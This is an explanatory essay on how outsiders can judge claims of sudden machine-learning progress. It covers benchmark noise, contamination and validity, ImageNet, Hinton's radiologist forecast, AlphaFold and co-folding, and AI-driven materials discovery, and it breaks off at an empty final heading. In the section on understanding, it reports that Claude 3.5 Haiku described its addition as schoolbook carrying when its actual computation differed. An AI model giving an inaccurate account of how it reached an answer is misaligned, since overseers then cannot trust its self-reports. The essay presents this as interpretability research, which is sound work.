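# Has machine learning advanced further than outsiders expect? How to judge claims of sudden progress

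## What it means to say that the field has advanced

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire an ability from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. It is used in most of what newspapers call artificial intelligence (AI), including photo search, machine translation, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and software that writes other software. Since 2012, researchers and companies have announced a series of large, apparently sudden advances. Most people who have to decide how much of this to believe are outsiders, meaning they do no machine-learning research themselves, though many are experts in something else.

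"The field has advanced" can refer to performance, breadth or understanding. Performance improves when systems do more than they did, or do the same things better. Breadth increases when one system does more kinds of things. Understanding improves when researchers are better able to predict what a method will do, explain why it works and test it properly. The three are easy to confuse because news of progress is nearly always reported as a performance score. Researchers rely on scores too. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they justify a new machine learning method largely by showing that it beats the best previous result on a standard test.

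### How the systems learn

Nearly all the systems at issue rest on deep learning. A deep-learning model is a network of simple computing units arranged in many layers. The units are called neurons because they loosely resemble those of the brain. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, which is a number. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, compares its output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. After enough rounds, the network can handle new examples too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a model that processes images, in which the first layers might come to detect edges and the deeper ones to combine edges into faces. Engineers don't write the edge detector themselves. Training gives them a very long list of numbers that works, so their understanding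 of the model can lag far behind its performance.

A network could get its training examples right merely by storing them, so researchers split their data into a training set, which they may use however they like, and a test set, which they use only to rank the finished models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that in image recognition, model rankings carry over well from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. A model that scores 91% is probably better than one that scores 88% on the same test, but it won't necessarily get 91% of cases right elsewhere.

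A large language model is a big network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label it by hand, and companies could train on whatever they could collect from the internet. This undermined the old split between training and test data, since testers can no longer be sure which questions were in a model's training data. Companies then train the model further, rewarding outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a program can verify. More recently they have trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which takes more computing power when the model is used and has brought large gains on hard problems. The most capable general-purpose models at a given date are called frontier models.

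A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, using the example of GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer questions such as how many pages a year a man writes if he sends a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week. The metric is an exact match with the right number, in this case 624.

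Other benchmarks require a more complex setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how 93 software developers vetted the programming benchmark of the same name, with three reviewing each item, and kept 500 real problems that users had reported in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, then edits the code. The tester runs small programs to check the result, and the score is the share of problems that pass.

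### Each kind of advance without the others

BabyAI is a set of simulated grid worlds in which a program follows written instructions. On its hardest level, one published program scored 77% and its successor scored 90%. Both had trained only on that level, with a million demonstrations. The successor clearly performed better, but it did not handle a wider range of tasks.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports those two figures beside the 75% scored by its own system, Gato. Gato was worse at this level than either specialist, but it was a single network with one set of weights, trained on 604 distinct tasks, and it could also play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It passed half of the expert score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. On Atari, it still scored lower than the single-game programs whose recorded play it had trained on.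 So breadth can grow while performance on a given task stays the same or falls. Gato's breadth was also limited, since it had trained on those tasks. Claims of transfer, meaning improvement on tasks for which a system was not specifically trained, need separate evidence, as does the idea that one general factor lies behind scores on many tests.

Researchers' understanding of a system can grow without any change in the system. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two computations running in parallel, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which does not match what the researchers saw inside it. These findings did not make the model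 any better at addition. They also gave only a partial understanding, because the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work to analyse. Anthropic concedes that developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do. Those models had still become better and broader, so performance and breadth can evidently advance without much understanding.

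### What moves a score besides ability

Benchmark scores vary partly by chance. GPQA-Diamond, a much-cited test of hard science questions, has only 198 questions. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% under different prompts and settings, a spread that was not statistically significant. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 3 percentage points for a score of 77% on 198 questions. A lead of two or three points on a test of this size may therefore be due to chance.

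A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. The result, R, is used to compute S = exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Suppose a test has 2,500 questions, and the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The paper's formula gives the gap a standard error of about 4.7 points, so R is 0.42 and S is 0.84. If the fifth-best model had scored 90%, S would be 0.40.

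In one study of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had a saturation score of 0.7 or more, which the study classes as high or very high. I trust the study's ranking of benchmarks more than that count.

The formula treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which inflates the noise (the usual calculation would give 0.7 points instead of those 4.7). When Akhtar and colleagues varied this choice, about four in five benchmarks changed category, although their order changed little. The index also rises when the leading models cluster at a low score, so a high value does not show that any model has mastered the task.

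Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, which inflates its score. If a model can solve 60% of questions it has never seen, but has memorised 30 of the questions on a 100-question test, it gets those 30 right plus 60% of the other 70, for a score of 72. It gains 12 points because it would otherwise have missed 40% of the memorised questions. A model that can solve 95% of unseen questions would gain only 1.5 points from the same leak. Contamination therefore raises the scores of weak models most, and can make them look closer to the best models than they are.

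Outsiders seldom know how many test questions a model has memorised, but researchers can write a new test and compare the model's scores on the two. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of the GSM8K benchmark. People asked to pick the new problem out of a set of five were right 22% of the time, against 20% by guessing, and people solving against the clock found the new set no harder. Some models still did worse on it, by up to 8%. Even these models could solve many of the new problems, and the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that strong models had learned elementary reasoning, even if they had seen test questions in training. That is plausible, but a model that already solves nearly every problem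 has little to gain from memorising answers, so a small drop is weak evidence that its training data contained no test questions.

A model can also see an answer in training without memorising it. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and nothing in the question to show which was right, and trained versions of two openly available models on the answers to half of them at a time. Although each training record appeared 32 times, exposure raised accuracy by only 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing. It still added 2.8 to 5.6 points after Singh restructured the tasks. This is a single-author preprint on artificial tasks, and its figures can't be used to correct commercial models' scores, but it suggests that rewording test questions is a poor way to remove the advantage of having seen the answers.

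Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. When Epoch AI overhauled its own harness, test environment and usage limits in February 2026, the models it re-tested scored significantly higher. Someone who wants work done can fairly count such gains as progress, because the harness is part of the system they use, but finding out whether this year's model is better than last year's requires holding the harness fixed.

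### Whether the test measures the right ability

A clean and well-run test may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The term comes from psychology, where traits such as personality can't be observed directly. Bean and colleagues studied how carefully benchmark builders attend to construct validity, starting with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model, first checked against human judgements on 50 articles, screened these for relevance and left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remainder and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

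The reviewers answered 21 questions about each article, covering what it set out to measure, how it chose and scored its tasks, and what it claimed. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the rest readers can't tell whether a lead is due to chance. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

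If anything, the 53.4% is too high, since it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. But the coding involved judgement, and where two people reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which headlines are often based on.

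Although few benchmarks come with evidence of their validity, some may still be valid. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but see a problem when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general. People also read scores too broadly when they treat them as a measure of practical usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, describes systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image. It warns that pre-release test results often overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

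### Four questions for any claimed advance

**What was measured?** The answer should name the tasks, the metric, the harness and the baseline, which is the older or simpler method the new one is compared with. A claim such as "It can program" needs a measurement behind it, such as the share of 500 reported problems that the model fixed under stated conditions.

It matters who ran the test, because developers know best how to get good results from their own models but also have the most to gain from a high score. Their reported scores can still be reliable. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI found that they matched independent runs. But developers may run a test differently. For two of its models, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties.

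A higher score on one test can lead people to make claims about a system's range of abilities, its understanding or its effect on somebody's job. Each of these claims needs evidence beyond the score.

Later work may repeat a result on new questions, or find that it depended on the original ones. For example, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after finding that models had seen some of its problems and solutions in training.

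## Image recognition and the forecast that radiologists would be replaced

In 2012 a deep-learning program won the main annual contest in image recognition by such a wide margin that most researchers in the field changed their methods. By 2015 researchers claimed that such programs recognised objects better than people, and in 2016 one of the 2012 winners said people should stop training radiologists.

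### The 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, sorted by what they show. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including cowboy boots and some 120 breeds of dog. As Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the teams trained their programs on the same set of more than a million labelled photographs, then tested them on 100,000 others whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the single official label.

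The best entry in the ImageNet competition had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, reduced it to 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. The Toronto program, now known as AlexNet, was a convolutional network, which learns small filters and applies each one across the whole picture, so a filter that picks out fur in one corner also works in the others. In older systems, people designed most of the features the program looked for.

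Specialists had good reasons to believe the result. Entrants had never seen the labels, so they could not tune their programs to them. With 100,000 photographs, the standard error was about a tenth of a percentage point, and the gap was nearly ten points. The same team also won the task of drawing a box around the object, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0% for the next entry.

Other groups then repeated the success, which was probably the most persuasive evidence. In 2013, 24 teams entered, more than in the three previous years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The best error rate fell to 11.7% that year and to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won.

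### Where the human score came from

In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They described this as the first result to surpass "human-level performance", which they put at 5.1%.

That 5.1% was the error rate of one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 sample pictures for each category. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the researchers relied on two people who had practised. The first practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% of those wrong. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

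If the second person had been the benchmark, machines would have matched humans in 2013. Both people labelled 204 of the photographs, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4% of these. The Microsoft program was still well behind that combined result. Its error rate was only 0.16 percentage points below the first person's 5.1%, which was measured on 1,500 photographs and has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

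The program and the people also made different kinds of mistakes. More than a third of the first person's mistakes were confusions between similar species or breeds, and another quarter came from forgetting that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet, the program in that comparison, was much better with dog breeds, but about a fifth of its mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused none of the person's mistakes. An equal number of errors therefore doesn't mean that a program and a person see equally well. Kaiming He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

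### The same test, built again

By 2019 researchers had spent years adjusting their models to do well on the same ImageNet photographs, so scores could have risen without the models getting any better at recognizing new ones. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test with new photographs in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

They collected new photographs from Flickr, the main source of the old ones, that had been uploaded at around the same time. They showed grids of 48 pictures to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked which ones contained a given object, using the original instructions. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it became its selection frequency. Because the grids also contained old test pictures, the researchers could choose new ones that workers picked about as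 often. They removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand and kept ten for each category, or 10,000 in all.

Every model did worse, losing 11 to 14 points of accuracy when only the first guess counted. The model that had led fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses allowed, it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

The order of the models, however, hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

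new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Under this formula, a model that scores 70% on the old test gets 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% gets 68.6%, so a 10-point lead grows slightly, to 11.1 points. If years of tuning had produced gains that didn't carry over to new images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost a little less than the others. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might have inflated all the scores by a similar amount, which their experiment could not detect.

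Their preferred explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. They made another version of the test from the pictures that workers had picked most often, and the models scored about 2 points higher on it than on the original, instead of 12 points lower. Both versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, yet the scores differed by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest of nearly all the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

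*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) compared five people with several models at labelling pictures from both the old and the new test. An answer counted as correct if it named any object in the picture. The people's accuracy changed by less than 1 point between the tests, while the models' accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points. The best model beat two of the five people on the old test but scored below all five on the new one, although its gap to the weakest person was within the margin of error.

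Errors in the labels are another reason to distrust the absolute score. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet set on which researchers usually report results. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories, and found that a third of the pictures should have had more than one label.

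EVA-02, one of the strongest models they tested, scores 91.3% against the old labels after leaving out pictures without a valid category. The published figures imply that at most 88.5 percentage points of this score came from pictures whose old label was acceptable. So EVA-02 gave the same wrong answer as the original labellers on at least a third of the mislabelled pictures. It may have learned their mistakes from the training data, or it may confuse the same look-alike snakes. Either way, these matches raise its score but don't make it better at recognising objects.

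### Right about the order, wrong about the level

A test set rebuilt to resemble the old one can't show whether the ranking depends on ImageNet itself. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore made a dataset of the same size but otherwise as different as they could make it. They took its pictures from a crawl of the web, used none of ImageNet's categories, and had software assign the labels. They then used it to train the main network designs of the ImageNet era, from AlexNet to models of the 2020s, from scratch. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier designs by a similar amount.

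A benchmark can thus rank methods correctly but give a wrong estimate of how well they perform. Salaudeen's lecture slides, *What Benchmarks Really Measure*, describe this as the difference between evaluating methods and evaluating models. A researcher choosing a network design needs only the ranking, but a hospital buying a finished program needs to know how often it will be wrong on the hospital's own patients, and a score from elsewhere can be badly misleading about that.

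The *ImageNot* pictures still came from the internet, so an identical ranking of models on them does not guarantee the same ranking on X-rays. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt also found that models trained on ImageNet did much worse when tested, without retraining, on a version of it assembled from web captions. They attribute this to ImageNet's makers choosing pictures by looking at them, which favoured stereotypical and overly simple examples.

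### Hinton's forecast and what happened

In 2016 Hinton told a conference audience that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Later accounts often shorten this to a prediction that the profession would be gone by 2021. His prediction was about skill at reading scans, but his advice made sense only if reading scans was most of a radiologist's job.

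Both dates have now arrived, and radiologists are still in demand. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) gives their average salary in 2025 as $571,000. *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (Assodigitale, 2026) reports a projection that their number will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades, or less than 1% a year. This is also a forecast, but it contradicts Hinton's. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners and don't interpret the results, so their shortage is evidence of demand for scans, and only indirectly of demand for radiologists.

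According to Assodigitale, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,400 medical devices with AI by early 2026, and about three quarters of them were for radiology. The total includes software that drafts reports or sorts scans by urgency, as well as programs that detect disease. Authorisation only permits a company to sell a product, so the count is weak evidence of how many hospitals use one.

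Trials give better evidence of what the software can do. Assodigitale cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials that found AI-assisted colonoscopies detect more polyps than conventional ones. But radiologists don't perform colonoscopies, and the software in these trials assisted doctors rather than replacing them.

Software could save radiologists a lot of time while still involving them in every case. Suppose two radiologists normally read each mammogram in a breast-screening programme, and software now picks out the riskiest tenth for two readings and sends the rest to a single radiologist. Readings per 100 mammograms would fall from 200 to 110.

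### Why accuracy on images was not enough

Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake in a June 2026 interview. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), a partisan commentary against AI regulation, quotes the interview. One reason is that he knew too little about the job. He based his idea of a radiologist on a former student, a qualified doctor who didn't much like people and had found a job where he only interpreted scans. Most radiologists also talk to patients and help plan their treatment.

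The other reason is that demand for scans is elastic, meaning people buy more when the price falls. The radiologist's time is a significant part of the cost of a scan. If software halves that time and hospitals then perform twice as many scans, they need as many radiologists as before.

Reading the scans is also difficult. ImageNet has a similar number of test pictures for each category, whereas many dangerous conditions are rare. A program that misses every case of a disease present in one scan in 1,000 loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Hospitals also differ in their scanners and patients. Recht and colleagues copied a dataset as carefully as they could, and scores on the copy still fell by more than 11 percentage points, so a program is unlikely to always perform as well in a hospital that contributed nothing to its training data.

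Even a program that beats radiologists on average may not be safe on its own. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist quoted by Assodigitale, imagines software that finds 95% of the nodules in chest scans while radiologists find 90%. A radiologist might still spot some of the 5% that the software misses. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 0.5% of nodules. In practice their mistakes will overlap more than that, and when they disagree, the radiologist has to work out whether the software has found something real. The doctor who signs the report is also responsible for it, and so has a strong reason to look at the scan, which takes much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

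### Early or wrong

Hinton now calls his prediction "way early". According to Newsbeast's *Ο «νονός του ΑΙ» υποστηρίζει ότι χάρη στην έγκαιρη διάγνωση*, a Greek report of his views from early 2026, he expects doctors and AI working together to do best for quite some time.

"Early" is a reasonable description of the forecast about reading scans. Software already helps radiologists spot abnormalities and decide which scans are urgent, and it will probably take over more of the work. The advice about training is harder to defend, because a doctor who started a five-year specialist training in 2016 would have finished in 2021 and found plenty of work. Hinton's own two reasons, elastic demand and the variety of the job, aren't about timing, because both would still have applied if excellent software had arrived on schedule.

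Extra scans may not protect radiologists indefinitely, though, because they create work for radiologists only while each scan still takes some of their time. If hospitals came to trust software to read most scans with no doctor involved, the number of scans could multiply while the need for radiologists fell. Anyone who defends the forecast as merely early should therefore give a new date by which they expect this to happen, because without one no outcome could prove the forecast wrong.

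## Protein structure prediction, judged by a blind contest

Since 1994 biologists have run a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins before anyone has published those shapes. This is a stricter test than Hinton's claim received. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a deep-learning program from Google's sister company DeepMind, won by so much that the organisers considered the central problem largely solved.

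A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds. Most of these chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the amino acid sequence from a gene is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and may fail. Because the sequence specifies the shape, a program should in principle be able to predict the shape from the sequence. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes half a century of attempts to do so.

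### How the contest works

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods were of little use to biologists. Some groups had apparently already known the structures they claimed to predict. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others responded by setting up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which takes place every two years.

The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures the laboratories have not released or are still working out. Teams receive only the sequences and have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors, who know each team only by a number, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

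The main score, GDT-TS, comes from laying the predicted chain over the real one and measuring how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. The distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-millionths of a millimetre:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 Å of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. A prediction with 60% of atoms within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores about 84. One badly placed loop lowers the score by only a few points, whereas it could greatly inflate an average of the distances. Very roughly, a score of 20 means a random shape, 50 means the right overall shape, and anything above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

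### The result of 2020

Progress largely stalled between 2002 and 2016. In 2018 the best scores on hard proteins jumped from around 40 to over 60, after leading teams adopted convolutional networks, the kind of program that had won the ImageNet contest. The first AlphaFold ranked first that year, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the proteins.

AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in 2020. Even on the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60. The median is slightly below 95, but Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors, judged it to be within the range of experimental structures.

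The assessors, who knew AlphaFold 2 as group 427, were suspicious at first. One of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. To check, Lupas and colleagues used a microbial receptor whose structure they had been unable to solve for almost a decade, despite having good X-ray data. X-ray measurements lack part of the information needed to reconstruct a structure, but a sufficiently accurate guess at the shape can often supply it. AlphaFold 2's prediction scored around 80 and let them solve the structure readily. The next-best predictions, at around 55, had too many local errors to be good starting points.

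Nobody could have leaked that answer, because nobody had it. A biologist who knew nothing about neural networks could therefore accept the result at once. Biologists had used the measure for two decades, earlier scores were available for comparison, and the right answers came from physical measurements rather than the opinions of people labelling pictures.

Later rounds confirmed it. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, probably because most predictions already match experimental results to within experimental error.

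### What the result left out

Lupas and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has solved the basic task of predicting protein structure for most proteins, provided that the protein has a fixed shape and the program can consult databases of known sequences and structures. But it did not predict how a protein reaches its shape, how it moves, or how it interacts with other molecules. It was also weak on mutations. Researchers had found that some small, biologically plausible changes to a sequence produced large and doubtful changes in the predicted structure.

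The 2024 contest covered several of these harder tasks. For RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, deep learning did no better than older methods, and both did very poorly when no similar structure was known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that there are far fewer RNA structures to learn from. Predictions for molecules that switch between shapes were also mostly poor.

Results were better for drugs, most of which are small molecules that bind to a protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the protein and the bound molecule together, which researchers call co-folding. In the contest it placed half of the molecules within about 1 Å of their true positions, although the proteins were familiar drug targets. All teams' predictions of how strongly each molecule binds were much worse. The best rank correlation with experiment was 0.42, which means that about 71% of pairs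 of molecules were in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. Giving the teams the true structures did not improve these predictions.

### Altering the binding site

A co-folding model might place a drug correctly because it has learned how atoms attract and repel one another, or because it has memorised where drugs usually sit in that protein. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried to distinguish these explanations by changing the protein so that the drug should no longer fit.

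They began with ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, and a human protein that binds it. They replaced the 11 amino acids touching ATP in three ways: with glycine, which is tiny and leaves little for ATP to bind to; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket; and with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models mostly kept ATP in or near the old pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping, which is physically impossible.

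Masters and colleagues then repeated the alterations on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3 alone. Among the complexes with high confidence scores, the model had placed 78% of the molecules within 2 Å of the true position. After the alterations, it still placed 42% to 52% of them there.

The glycine test is weaker evidence than the others. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so Masters and colleagues ran physical simulations of the first one to check what should happen. ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the original protein and 42% of the time after the glycine change, so a model that leaves it in place isn't clearly wrong. ATP never stayed bound when the pocket was filled or its properties were reversed, so leaving it in place is an error in those two tests.

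The models did react to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups (a carbon and three hydrogens) to a sugar, which weakens its binding to a protein, AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out of the pocket gradually. Another model, Chai-1, removed it after the first addition. The researchers count this in Chai-1's favour, but in their own simulations the sugar was still bound 81% of the time after that addition.

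They attribute the failures to the search for related proteins that most of these programs run before predicting a structure. A protein with 11 altered amino acids still has the same relatives, so the network receives almost the same input and gives almost the same answer. Lupas and colleagues had dismissed as semantics the objection that a solution should involve understanding. That's fair if you only want the shape of a natural protein, but a drug designer keeps changing the molecule and needs to know what each change will do.

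### Proteins the models have not seen

On PoseBusters, a common test of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, AlphaFold 3 placed about 80% of molecules within 2 Å of their experimentally determined positions. The test uses structures published after the model's training data ends. But Walters points out in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that laboratories often publish structures nearly identical to earlier ones, and that some of those are in the test.

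*Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar and colleagues, 2025) therefore collected 2,600 later complexes in a benchmark called Runs N' Poses and sorted them by similarity to the training data. The success rates of four leading models fell almost in a straight line as similarity decreased, reaching about 20% on the least similar complexes according to IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models*. The paper concludes that the models largely memorise.

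Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*. They had determined how 557 molecules bind to a coronavirus protein but had never disclosed the structures, and they tested whether programs could predict them. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 Å of their measured positions, Boltz-2 placed 52%, and a conventional physics-based program placed 41%. AlphaFold 3 did no worse on molecules unlike those in its training data.

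I think the two studies are consistent. Kim and colleagues used one protein, and up to 326 structures of it with other molecules were already public, so they tested the models on new molecules in a familiar pocket. Škrinjar and colleagues also varied the pocket. Together, the studies suggest that the models can handle a new drug for a well-studied protein but are much less reliable on a new protein. Kim and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 missed movements of the protein. It predicted a twist near the drug in only 4 of the 19 cases where one occurred, and did not predict that a loop would open in any of the 20 cases where one did.

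Developers have since reported better scores. *Pearl* (2025), from the company Genesis, reports 85.2% on Runs N' Poses, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3, but Walters noted in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* that the model still struggled with unfamiliar complexes. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, announced a system that, according to figures relayed by Dubach, reached 50% on the hardest cases, compared with about 23% for AlphaFold 3. The company has kept the system private, and according to Scientific American, outside scientists are left guessing how to match it.

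A newer claim uses structures of a virus protein published by OpenBind, a British project. The structures were not in public training sets, according to Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026). Genesis' *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) reports that its improved system succeeded on 78% of 802 complexes. A loop beside the pocket has to move before any of these molecules can bind, so the system must have predicted a movement of the kind AlphaFold 3 missed. But Genesis ran the test itself, on a single protein, after the answers were public, and counted a success if any of 25 attempts was right. With one attempt per molecule, the rate was 55%. An entry in the next CASP would be better evidence.

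### New materials without sealed answers

Chemists had no such contest to test two claims about new materials that appeared in *Nature* on the same day in November 2023. The first concerned GNoME, a Google DeepMind program that proposes crystals and estimates their energy. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics checks the promising ones, and the results go back into the training data. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million new structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be good candidates. "Stable" here means the calculation found no competing combination of compounds with lower energy. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

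The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by its paper, and pointed to the hundreds of materials that others had made. Those materials show that the program can identify crystals that exist, but they are weak evidence of how many of the other 380,000 anyone could make or would want.

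The second claim was about A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixes and heats powders, then uses software to identify the product from its X-ray pattern. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) reported 41 novel compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. The same system made the samples and checked whether they were the intended compounds.

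Leeman and colleagues (2024) checked the products by hand and concluded that none was a new material. They argued that in about two thirds of cases the lab had probably made a known compound. The predicted crystals gave each element its own fixed positions, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random, which the software had not accounted for.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab team, replied in a post quoted by Chemistry World that a human could analyse the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski and colleagues later re-analysed the patterns by hand in an *Author Correction*. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes, called four inconclusive, and removed another compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science, and the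 word no longer appears in the paper's title.

The correction withdraws the claim that outsiders had found most exciting, but the automation is still a real achievement, since a robot made dozens of compounds without being given their recipes. A blind test could have settled the identifications before publication, by sending the powders to chemists who didn't know what the software had concluded. Checking whether the compounds were new would have required a separate search of known compounds.

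### A broad method and narrow systems

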